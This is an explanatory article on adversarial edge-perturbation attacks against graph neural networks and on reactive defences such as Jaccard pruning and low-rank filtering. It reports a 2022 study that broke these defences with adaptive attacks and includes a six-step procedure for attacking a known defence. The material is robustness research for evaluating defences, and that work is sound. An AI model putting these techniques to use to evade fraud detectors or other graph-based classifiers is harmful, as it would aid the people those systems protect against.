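# Detecting and removing adversarial changes to graphs at test time: how reactive defences for graph neural networks work and where they fail

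## Background: how a few changed links mislead a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as accounts joined by payments or papers joined by citations. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery, power grids and fraud detection. A GNN computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. This makes GNNs accurate, but it also lets an attacker change their outputs by altering a few links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraudsters can evade detection by a credit-scoring system by faking connections to customers with high credit.

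Such small, deliberate changes are called adversarial attacks. Some defences build or train a model that is harder to mislead. Reactive defences leave the model as it is and work on its input. Before the model makes its prediction, they flag the edges or nodes that an attacker has probably tampered with, or rebuild a cleaner graph.

### Graphs, matrices and the graph convolutional network

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In a citation graph, where each node is a paper, a row typically records which words of a fixed vocabulary the paper contains. In node classification, a few nodes of one large graph carry labels, such as a paper's topic, and the model predicts the labels of the others. In graph classification, each whole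 graph gets one label, such as whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth. Most work on attacks and defences concerns node classification.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard GNN and the usual undefended baseline in robustness tests. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

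$H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node and starts as $H^{(0)}=X$. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own data. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree $\tilde d_i$ is the number of links node $i$ has, including the self-link. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For node $i$, the layer takes the rows of $i$ and its neighbours, multiplies each row $j$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, adds them up, and then applies $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$. The result is roughly an average in which well-connected neighbours count for less. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so each prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

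Averaging helps because linked nodes tend to share a class or similar features, a property called homophily. In one comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignores links reached 55.9% accuracy, while a two-layer GCN reached 79.8%.

The experiments on attack and defence repeatedly use four citation graphs. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the three small ones, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the fourth, OGB-arXiv.

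| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 |

Edge counts vary a little with how researchers clean the data, and many robustness papers use Cora-ML, a similar graph of about 2,800 nodes, instead of Cora. Even OGB-arXiv is small compared with the graphs used in industry.

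### A worked example

Suppose each node carries a single number, positive for typical members of class A and negative for class B. The model is one GCN layer with $W=1$ and no $\sigma$, and it answers "A" whenever the result is above zero. The target node has the value 0.2, so it is a weak A. Its three neighbours all belong to class A, each with the value 0.5 and three links of its own. Counting self-links, every degree is 4 and every weight is 1/4, and the target's representation is

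$$\frac{0.2}{4} + \frac{3 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.425.$$

The attacker now links the target to a class B node with value −1 and one existing link. The target's degree rises to 5 and the new neighbour's to 3, so the target's representation becomes $0.2/5 + 1.5/\sqrt{20} - 1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.117$. A second link to another such node changes it to $0.2/6 + 1.5/\sqrt{24} - 2/\sqrt{18} \approx -0.132$, and the model classifies the target as B. The target's features, its three original links and the model's weights have not changed.

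The formula also shows that an added link does more harm when the new neighbour and the target have few other links. If the first new neighbour had been a hub with 98 links of its own, its weight would have been about 0.045 instead of 0.258, and the attack would have barely changed the result. If the target had had twenty class A neighbours instead of three, the attacker would have needed nine of the damaging links instead of two.

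Ngo and colleagues re-tested seven attacks on GNNs, allowing one edge change per target, on targets the model had classified correctly. The strongest attack made an undefended GCN misclassify 32% of the targets on Cora, 35% on Citeseer and 36% on Pubmed. Low-degree nodes were by far the easiest to flip. Misclassification rates for high-degree nodes were only 5% to 28% across four undefended models. Earlier studies mostly chose targets by the model's confidence and ignored degree, which Ngo and colleagues think made attacks look stronger than they are.

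### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the altered adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ that hurts the model most within a budget of $\Delta$ edge changes:

$$\max_{\tilde A}\; \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y$ holds the true labels, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that grows as predictions get worse. The norm counts changed entries, and the bound is $2\Delta$ because each undirected edge occupies two entries. Authors usually state the budget as a percentage of all edges or of a target node's degree. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are roughly $10^{59}$ ways to choose ten pairs to flip. Trying them all is infeasible, so all practical attacks are approximations.

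An evasion attack alters the graph after training, so $\theta$ keeps the values learned on the clean graph. A poisoning attack alters the graph before training, so $\theta$ is learned from $\tilde A$ and the attacker's optimisation problem contains the training problem. Ngo and colleagues measured both with the same altered graphs, first testing the existing model and then retraining it on the altered graph. For Nettack, an attack described below, the average misclassification rate with one edge change was 27.8% before retraining and 32.5% after it.

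A local attack targets one node and usually has a budget tied to that node's degree, while a global attack uses a shared budget to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Attackers may also alter node features, or inject fake nodes and link them to real ones. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the data and the labels. A grey-box attacker has only the data and labels, and trains a surrogate model on them. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and labels and can only query the model for outputs.

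### The attacks that recur

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, a local attack. It replaces the GCN with a linear surrogate, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$ with $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$. It scores each allowed edge or feature change by how far it raises the highest-scoring wrong class above the current class, makes the best change, and repeats until the budget runs out. To make the changes inconspicuous, Nettack keeps the graph's degree distribution statistically close to the original and gives a node only features that already tend to occur with the ones it has. It can alter the target directly or, in an influencer attack, alter only other nodes, which affect the target through the averaging. Jin and colleagues note that influencer attacks do less damage for the same budget.

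*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, the standard global poisoning attack. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, like a learning rate, and differentiates the attacker's loss with respect to each entry of the matrix, through every training step. It flips the edge with the highest score from this calculation, recomputes the scores, and repeats until it reaches its limit on changes. It needs the data and a surrogate model, but no access to the victim model. Small changes of this kind could make a GCN perform worse than a simple baseline that ignores links.

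*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, to graphs. An edge either exists or does not, but gradient descent works on continuous values, so the attack gives every possible edge flip a value between 0 and 1 and follows the gradient of the attack loss. After each step, it clips the values to the range 0 to 1, first lowering them all by a common amount if needed to keep their sum within the budget. It then uses the final values as probabilities to draw many random sets of flips, and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget.

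PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes, so on OGB-arXiv the dense matrix alone takes about 115 GB. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), which handles only a random block of pairs at a time, keeps the pairs that have gained weight, and replaces the others with new random pairs. Training a model on OGB-arXiv and attacking it globally took less than two minutes. The paper also introduced a loss that concentrates the attack on nodes near the decision boundary, because the usual cross-entropy loss uses much of a small budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. PRBCD is an evasion attack, but *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts its block-wise search to poisoning.

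A global budget lets PRBCD rewire a node's whole neighbourhood, because 5% of the edges of Cora-ML comes to several hundred changes, while most of its nodes have fewer than three links. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that most of the nodes whose predictions PRBCD changes receive more edge changes than they had links, and they argue that a node altered so heavily may really have changed class. Their locally constrained variant, LRBCD, also caps the changes per node, normally at half its degree. It accepts edge flips from the highest score down, skipping any that would exceed the global budget or either endpoint's cap. On Cora-ML with a 25% budget, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% on the clean graph to 38.0% under PRBCD and 48.5% under LRBCD, so about ten points of the loss under PRBCD came from rewiring that the caps rule out.

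### Reactive defences, and what "without retraining" means

A reactive defence inserts a detector or a purifier between the incoming graph and the classifier. A detector scores each edge, node or feature by how likely it is to be adversarial. The usual quality measure is AUC, the probability that a random adversarial edge scores higher than a random clean one. A purifier $P$ outputs a cleaned graph, and the prediction becomes $f_\theta(P(\tilde A, X))$. Deleting everything a detector scores above a threshold makes it a crude purifier, but other purifiers can also restore links that the attacker removed.

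A detector's AUC does not show how much accuracy the classifier loses when genuine edges are deleted. Suppose an attacker adds 271 edges to Cora, 5% of the total, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine ones. Deleting every flagged edge then removes 244 adversarial edges and about 271 genuine ones. Whether this helps the classifier depends on how much it needed the genuine edges, so accuracy after cleaning, on both attacked and untouched graphs, is more informative than the detection score.

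Adversarial training attacks the current model at each training step, then updates its weights on the attacked graph. Xu and colleagues proposed an early version for GNNs. Gosch and colleagues later used adversarial training on a GNN that learns how far to spread information along links. Their model kept 74.4% accuracy on Cora-ML under the 25% LRBCD attack that left the GCN at 48.5%. Robust architectures instead change the GNN's layers, for example by replacing the average over neighbours with something closer to a median, so that a few extreme neighbours have little effect. Both approaches require a new model, whereas a reactive defence is appealing because it can be placed in front of a model already in use.

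"Without retraining" therefore means only that, in the evasion setting, the classifier keeps the weights it learned from the clean graph. The detector or purifier may still need training, sometimes on clean graphs and sometimes on simulated attacks, and this can take more computation than training the classifier did. Under poisoning, the phrase mostly does not apply, because the altered graph is the training data. Weights fitted to it are already damaged, and cleaning the graph afterwards does not repair them. The purifier has to run first, and the classifier has to train on its output.

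In the evasion setting, robustness results can also mislead when the learning is transductive, as it is on the small benchmark graphs. The test nodes and their links are then already present during training, and only their labels are missing. Gosch and colleagues point out that a defender can store this clean graph and, at test time, substitute it for whatever graph arrives. This defence is a purifier, and it gives perfect robustness without losing accuracy, but it is useless because it also overwrites every legitimate change. They also showed that the gains earlier work had credited to adversarial training came mostly from self-training, in which the model learns from its own guesses on the clean test nodes. A purifier trained on the clean version of the graph it must later clean has the same opportunity to exploit clean test data. The inductive setting removes this opportunity because the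 test nodes are absent during training.

### Transfer attacks, adaptive attacks and the upper bound

A model's robust accuracy at budget $\Delta$ is its accuracy on the worst graph the budget allows. An attack finds one bad graph, but others within the budget may be worse, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowers this upper bound, but withstanding an attack, however strong, does not prove that a defence works.

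How loose the bound is depends on which model the attacker optimised against. A transfer (non-adaptive) attack optimises the graph changes against another model, usually a plain GCN, and then runs the defended model on the resulting graph. An adaptive attack optimises them against the defended system, with full knowledge of the defence.

Suppose a filter in front of the classifier in the worked example deletes any edge whose endpoints differ by more than 1. The attacker's two links join nodes with values 0.2 and −1, a difference of 1.2, so the filter removes both and protects the target. In a transfer test, the filter would appear completely successful. But an attacker who knows the rule can pick class B nodes with the value −0.7, which the filter lets through, and flip the target with three links instead of two. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues,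 2023) reports adaptive attacks on seven published defences, most of which did little or no better than an undefended GCN.

Attacking a model directly can work better than attacking it through a surrogate, even when the model has no defence. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes of OGB-arXiv with a budget of a quarter of each node's degree. PRBCD, computed directly against the GCN, succeeded on 92% of targets, while SGA, which uses a simplified surrogate, succeeded on 58%. Ngo and colleagues found that SGA did better than PRBCD on the same graph with budgets of one to five edges, but they ran PRBCD against a separately trained surrogate, so it no longer had the advantage of direct access.

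Transfer attacks are a fair model of an outsider with little information. Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks designed around a defence's mechanism because, they argue, neither side knows the other's model or strategy in practice, and Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything. But resisting transfer attacks is a poor basis for calling a defence robust, particularly a published one whose code anyone can download.

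Certificates give lower bounds on robustness by proving that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. These bounds tend to be very pessimistic for ordinary models. When Gosch and colleagues certified a randomised version of a standard GCN on Citeseer, only 1.7% of nodes had predictions that were guaranteed to stay correct against three added edges.

An attack can also fail when the defence is not robust. PRBCD follows gradients, so it needs a victim model that is at least approximately differentiable, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge. A purifier that deletes edges at a hard threshold or samples its cleaned graph at random can block or distort those gradients, and the attack then misses damaging graphs that exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues replace such steps with a smooth substitute while they compute the attack, then test the altered graph on the original defence.

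## Fixed filters: Jaccard pruning and low-rank approximation, and the 2022 re-test

The simplest purifiers apply a fixed rule to the graph and need no training of their own. Jaccard-GCN (2019) and SVD-GCN (2020) became standard baselines. Each relies on a pattern its designers noticed in the attacks of the time, and each did well in its original tests. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked both directly, along with five other defences, and much of the reported robustness disappeared.

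### Deleting links between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied existing attacks on a GCN in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. Changing edges was more effective than changing features, and the attacks mostly added edges, which tended to join the target to nodes with different features and a different label. On Cora-ML, for example, Nettack attacked a node with three links by removing its link to a fairly similar node and adding links to two nodes that shared none of its features.

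They measured similarity with the Jaccard score, which suits features that are either present or absent:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of features both nodes have, while $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features only one of them has. The score excludes features that both nodes lack. This matters in citation graphs, where most papers lack most words in the vocabulary and would otherwise all look alike.

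Suppose the target paper contains the words "graph", "kernel", "network" and "training", and a genuine neighbour contains "graph", "network" and "proof". The two papers share two of five distinct words, so $J = 2/5 = 0.4$. An attacker then links the target to a biology paper containing "cell", "enzyme" and "protein". These two papers share no words, so $J = 0$. Jaccard-GCN computes the score for every edge, deletes edges that score at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains. With the threshold at zero, it keeps the first edge and deletes the second.

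Wu and colleagues based this rule on a small experiment. They used Nettack to attack one Cora-ML node that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. A GCN trained on the altered graph put the node in the wrong class with confidence 0.998. They then trained a GCN that could also adjust the weight of each edge, and it put the node in the right class with confidence 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges with a Jaccard score of zero, all of which came from the attack. They reasoned that a fixed rule could do the same job in a single pass over the edges, without extra parameters.

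In their main test, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per graph with four methods and retrained the GCN on each altered graph, which makes this a poisoning test. Without the filter, the GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly under any attack. With the filter, it classified 60% to 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues concluded that the defence works independently of the attack, but none of the four attacks took the filter into account, so the test shows only that these attacks choose similar edges.

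An attacker who knows the rule can easily get around it. In the example above, a biology paper that also contains the word "graph" shares one word out of seven with the target, so $J \approx 0.14$ and the filter keeps the edge. This score is higher than the 0.113 of the genuine link that Nettack removed in the Cora-ML example.

Raising the threshold makes the attacker's task harder, but it also deletes more genuine links. *PEANUT* (2026), which introduces an attack that adds nodes to the graph, tests the Jaccard filter on Cora at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05. The higher threshold removed more of the attacker's edges, but it also removed many original edges, which lowered accuracy on the clean graph.

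The same difficulty affects any filter with a fixed rule. To preserve accuracy, the filter has to keep nearly all the genuine links, including those between fairly dissimilar nodes, so it must also accept every other pair of nodes that scores as well. Linked pairs are a tiny fraction of all the pairs in a graph such as Cora, so even a strict filter may leave many pairs to choose from, and the attacker needs only a few that join different classes. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the designers of several published defences had identified a property that separates clean from adversarial edges, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and built a filter on it. An attacker can then search only among the edges that the filter keeps.

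### Keeping only the strongest components of the graph

The second filter looks at the adjacency matrix as a whole and ignores what any individual pair of nodes has in common. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

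Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a vector with one entry per node, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the pattern. Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives $A_r$, the closest rank-$r$ approximation to $A$.

Large, dense groups of nodes produce large singular values, and a few scattered links produce small ones. Ten papers that are all linked to one another, taken alone, have a largest singular value of 9, while a node with $n$ links to otherwise unconnected nodes has one of only $\sqrt n$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree plus two, so against a node with three links it makes five changes, which have a largest singular value of $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.2$. Entezari and colleagues argued that if $\sigma_r$ is well above that, a rank-$r$ approximation keeps the dense groups and drops the attack. They found that Nettack mostly changed the graph's small singular values. Using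 a formula fitted to the degree distribution, they estimated that at rank 10 only about 0.1% of nodes on Citeseer and 0.2% on Cora-ML have enough links for an attack on them to survive.

SVD-GCN therefore replaces the adjacency matrix with $A_r$ and trains a GCN on it. The original version also replaces the feature matrix with a low-rank approximation. Rank 10 gave the best results. The table gives the fraction of 40 target nodes that each model classified correctly. The last two rows cover LowBlow, an attack that Entezari and colleagues built against their own defence.

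| | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GCN, Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SVD-GCN, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| SVD-GCN, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GCN, LowBlow | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| SVD-GCN, LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The approximation lowers accuracy on clean graphs by three to six points. It also makes a sparse matrix dense, because nearly every pair of nodes gets a small non-zero value. *GARNET* (2022), a later purifier, was designed partly to avoid this problem on large graphs.

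LowBlow takes the changes that Nettack made, replaces their strongest singular components with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to the graph. This roughly halved the accuracy of SVD-GCN. Entezari and colleagues did not consider it a serious threat, because it visibly changes the degrees of the best-connected nodes. When they allowed only changes that preserve the degree distribution, the attack again showed up mainly in the small singular values. They concluded that their defence stops attacks that are hard to notice.

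Mujkanovic and colleagues disagree on two points. LowBlow produces a dense matrix of fractional entries, which an attacker could not create by adding and deleting links. Even with this extra freedom, it did less damage than the attacks they later found within an ordinary budget. They also see no good reason to judge whether a change is noticeable by the degree distribution, which is one arbitrary property of the whole graph and has no clear connection to a particular node's class. Zügner and Günnemann had already found that enforcing this test barely weakens Metattack.

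### The re-test

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences published at major conferences and in journals, grouped them by how they work, and picked one from each category, usually the most cited one with public code. They picked two from the category that improves the graph without using labels, because its two popular approaches, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, rest on unrelated principles. They chose the defences before running any experiments and reported results for all of them.

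| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned adjacency matrix together with the classifier |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the features and penalises inconsistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Lowers the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer |
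| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain values less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median |

They left out adversarial training, partly because a defender under a poisoning attack has no clean graph to train on.

The experiments used Cora ML (2,485 nodes after cleaning) and Citeseer (2,110 nodes), each randomly split five times into training, validation and test nodes. They tested every defence against global and local attacks, made both before and after training. Global budgets went up to 15% of all edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, with degrees from 1 to 25, and had budgets of up to twice the target's degree.

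Many of the defences were fragile with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to be as robust as possible against adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way, which gave it a wider hidden layer and no dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). This makes the comparison more demanding than most, since a badly configured baseline can make a defence look more useful than it is. The comparison probably still favours the defences, because researchers have refined attacks on the GCN for years, while the attacks on the defences were new. The measured accuracy of the defences is therefore probably further above their true robust accuracy than the GCN's is.

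For each budget they kept the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, which gives a falling curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget $b$. To compare defences with a single number, they measured the area under this curve. For global attacks the area needs a stopping point, because accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, and nobody cares how a defence does once the attacker has rewritten half the graph. They stop where the curve meets the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links. Beyond that budget $b_0$, the defender would do better to throw the graph away. The relative area under the curve is

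$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db,$$

scaled so that 0% is the performance of the MLP and 100% would be perfect accuracy. It has nothing to do with the AUC of a detector, which concerns how well the detector ranks edges. A defence that gives up a lot of clean accuracy starts closer to the MLP's line and so gets a lower score, even if its accuracy never moves under attack.

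### Designing an attack on a known defence

The paper sets out a procedure in six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates, since a filter in front of the model calls for a different attack from an extra term in the training loss.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. Adversarial edges computed against a related model may work unchanged. For attacks on a single node, a greedy brute-force search, which tries every possible edge flip near the target and keeps the worst, needs no gradients at all.
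3. Launch an attack that follows gradients through the defended model. It helps to start with a cheap one-step method and move on to PGD. For poisoning, the best results came from differentiating through training, either with Metattack or with a new combination that they call Meta-PGD.
4. Fix the gradients. If a component of the defence blocks them or makes them unstable, change its settings, replace it with a smooth substitute, or leave it out while computing the attack.
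5. Choose a suitable loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can rise without any more nodes being wrong. A loss based on the margin between the true class and its strongest rival works better.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps and the learning rate.

The final test uses the original defence, so a bad substitute can weaken the attack but cannot make the defence look worse than it is.

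The attacks needed very little adaptation for Jaccard-GCN. An edge that the filter would delete has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack already skips it. Nettack and the brute-force search only had to be restricted to edges that survive the filter. A working attack took about half an hour.

A first version of the attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to build. Nettack does badly against this defence because the low-rank approximation removes most of the edges Nettack picks. Gradients could in principle steer an attack towards better edges, but they are nearly useless here because the singular vectors and their derivatives react strongly to small changes in the matrix. The gradient at one point therefore poorly predicts the effect of flipping an edge.

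Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the decomposition. They wrote the attacked matrix as $A + \delta A$, where $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes, and replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) with

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W.$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The first term does not depend on the attack, so the attacker computes it once. In the second term, $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a change to the edge between $i$ and $j$ will survive the approximation. To get it, they take the $r$ leading eigenvectors $v_k$ of the clean matrix, which for this purpose play the same role as its singular vectors, and form

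$$P = \sum_{k} v_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

$P$ projects onto the part of the space that the approximation keeps. $P_{ii}$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a change in the direction of node $i$ that remains after projection. Because the entries of $W$ are fixed, the gradient with respect to each possible edge flip is now stable, and it is small for edges that the filter would remove.

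For example, suppose a graph consists of several separate hubs, each linked to 100 outer nodes that have no other links, and the approximation keeps the two leading components of each hub. Then $P_{ii}$ is 1 for a hub and 0.01 for an outer node. A new link between two outer nodes has $W = 0.01$ and practically disappears. A link between a hub and another hub's outer node has $W \approx 0.5$, and a link between two hubs survives in full.

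Real graphs are less tidy, but the leading eigenvectors of the citation graphs also have only a few large entries, and the strongest attacks on SVD-GCN did connect nodes of very high degree. In their original argument for the defence, Entezari and colleagues treated the attack as a separate star of links around one target, whose strength they could compare with $\sigma_r$. That comparison does not cover changes between nodes that already dominate the strong components, because those changes add to the components themselves.

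The substitute can also be used in other attacks. Nettack adds the logarithm of $W$ to the score of each candidate edge, and the brute-force search skips edges with a weight below 0.2.

ProGNN was harder to attack. At first, the altered graphs worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by computing the attack against several copies trained with different seeds, dropping a slow-to-compute, non-differentiable term from the training loss, and starting the search from a graph that had already worked against a GCN. If they had stopped after the first attempts, ProGNN would have seemed robust. They therefore argue that whoever proposes a defence bears the burden of proof and should make a reasonable effort to break it.

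### What the attacks found

On average, adaptive attacks reduced the area under the robustness curve by 40% relative to non-adaptive ones, which is not the same as a 40-point drop in accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The non-adaptive comparison was fairly strong because, in the global setting, it used whichever of several attacks did the most damage to an ordinary GCN at each budget.

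Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. Results also depended on the graph, with GRAND doing better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

On Cora ML, global attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% under poisoning with a budget of 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% under evasion with a budget of 5%. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would give about 14%. Accuracy was already below 24% with a budget of 2%, or roughly 100 edges. The filter made the classifier far easier to attack than it was without any defence.

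The statistics of the adversarial edges undermine both original observations. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN necessarily used only edges with a non-zero Jaccard score, but these edges joined nodes of different classes just as often as the edges in attacks on the plain GCN. The Jaccard score is therefore a poor guide to whether an edge joins different classes once attackers adapt to it. Attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on the GCN did. Even against a GCN, some effective attacks were concentrated in the large singular values, contrary to the premise that adversarial changes appear mainly in the small ones.

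Most defences in the study are too slow for large graphs, but similarity filtering is fast enough to test on them. On OGB-arXiv, whose features are continuous, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the Jaccard score with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. The filtered model was somewhat more robust than a GCN to a non-adaptive attack. Under an adaptive attack with PRBCD, it was slightly worse than a GCN. This result comes from a single random seed, but it agrees with the results on the small graphs.

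### A reusable set of attacked graphs

Attacks often transferred from one defence to another, and graphs altered to attack ProGNN were especially damaging to other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published the altered graphs as a "unit test", named after the quick automatic checks used in software engineering. Researchers can test a new defence on these graphs without designing an attack. If any of the graphs wipes out the defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence is not robust in the worst case.

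Passing the unit test shows much less than failing it, because for any defence outside the original eight models (the seven defences and the GCN), the test consists of transfer attacks, though more varied ones than most. The 2022 re-test compared the attacks computed against each of the eight models in the global setting, and the attack designed for the model itself was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN is the clearest warning, because it would have passed part of the test if it had been invented after 2022 and run on the collection without the graphs made specifically for it, although a tailored attack breaks it.

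Researchers have used the collection, sometimes with more confidence than is justified. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to support a new robust architecture, reporting accuracy relative to a GCN. *GPromptShield* (2026), a paper on defending prompts for graph models, reports that the collection has about 2,700 graphs, with budgets from 0% to 15%, and calls it a minimal standard for evaluating adaptive robustness. That description is fair, but the graphs test adaptive robustness only for the models they were computed against.

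### Whether later work agrees

Results since the 2022 re-test mostly agree with it, though few studies have used its method. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) comes closest to repeating the re-test, applying adaptive local attacks to several of the same defences and two newer ones, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, on Cora ML and Citeseer. Only Soft-Median and the two newer models were clearly more robust than a GCN. Every model's accuracy fell steeply as the attack budget grew, and easily dropped below an MLP's.

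Two results in the large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues seem to conflict with the re-test. GNNGuard, which relies on feature similarity much as Jaccard-GCN does, was the best defence on graphs with high homophily. With one edge change per target, attacks computed after training made it misclassify only about 5% of targets. There were also only marginal differences between PRBCD computed against the defended model and PRBCD transferred from a surrogate. Neither result directly contradicts the re-test, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks crafted around a defence's mechanism. Running a standard gradient attack against a defended model is only the third of the six steps, and in the re-test the strongest attacks on GNNGuard picked nodes with very similar features.

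Their results for Jaccard-GCN are unimpressive even without adaptive attacks. Averaged over seven attacks with a single edge change, it misclassified 20.8% of targets on Cora, compared with 26.7% for a plain GCN. The corresponding figures were 19.6% and 25.4% on Citeseer, and 28.5% and 30.6% on Pubmed. These gains are far smaller than those Wu and colleagues found.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) includes both filters as baselines under two standard attacks, Metattack and PGD. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

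| Attack and graph | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 73.0 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 63.2 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Metattack, Pubmed | 60.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| PGD, Cora | 76.7 | 78.3 | 71.6 |
| PGD, Citeseer | 67.8 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| PGD, Pubmed | 75.3 | 73.8 | 81.9 |

Jaccard-GCN usually gains a few points. SVD-GCN gains a great deal on Pubmed, but under PGD it loses 5.1 points on Cora and 7.5 on Citeseer, so testing it on only one dataset can be misleading. Both filters are also baselines in the transfer comparison for GPR-GAE, a learned purifier that rebuilds the graph in steps.

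Newer work also shows that similarity filters depend on homophily. Ngo and colleagues tested GNNGuard on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. GNNGuard removed every edge, and the misclassification rate was zero under every attack. With no edges left, the model could not be misled by changes to them, but it could not benefit from them either. The relative area measure would score such a defence no higher than an MLP, whereas a plain attack success rate makes it look perfect.

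### How much a real attacker knows

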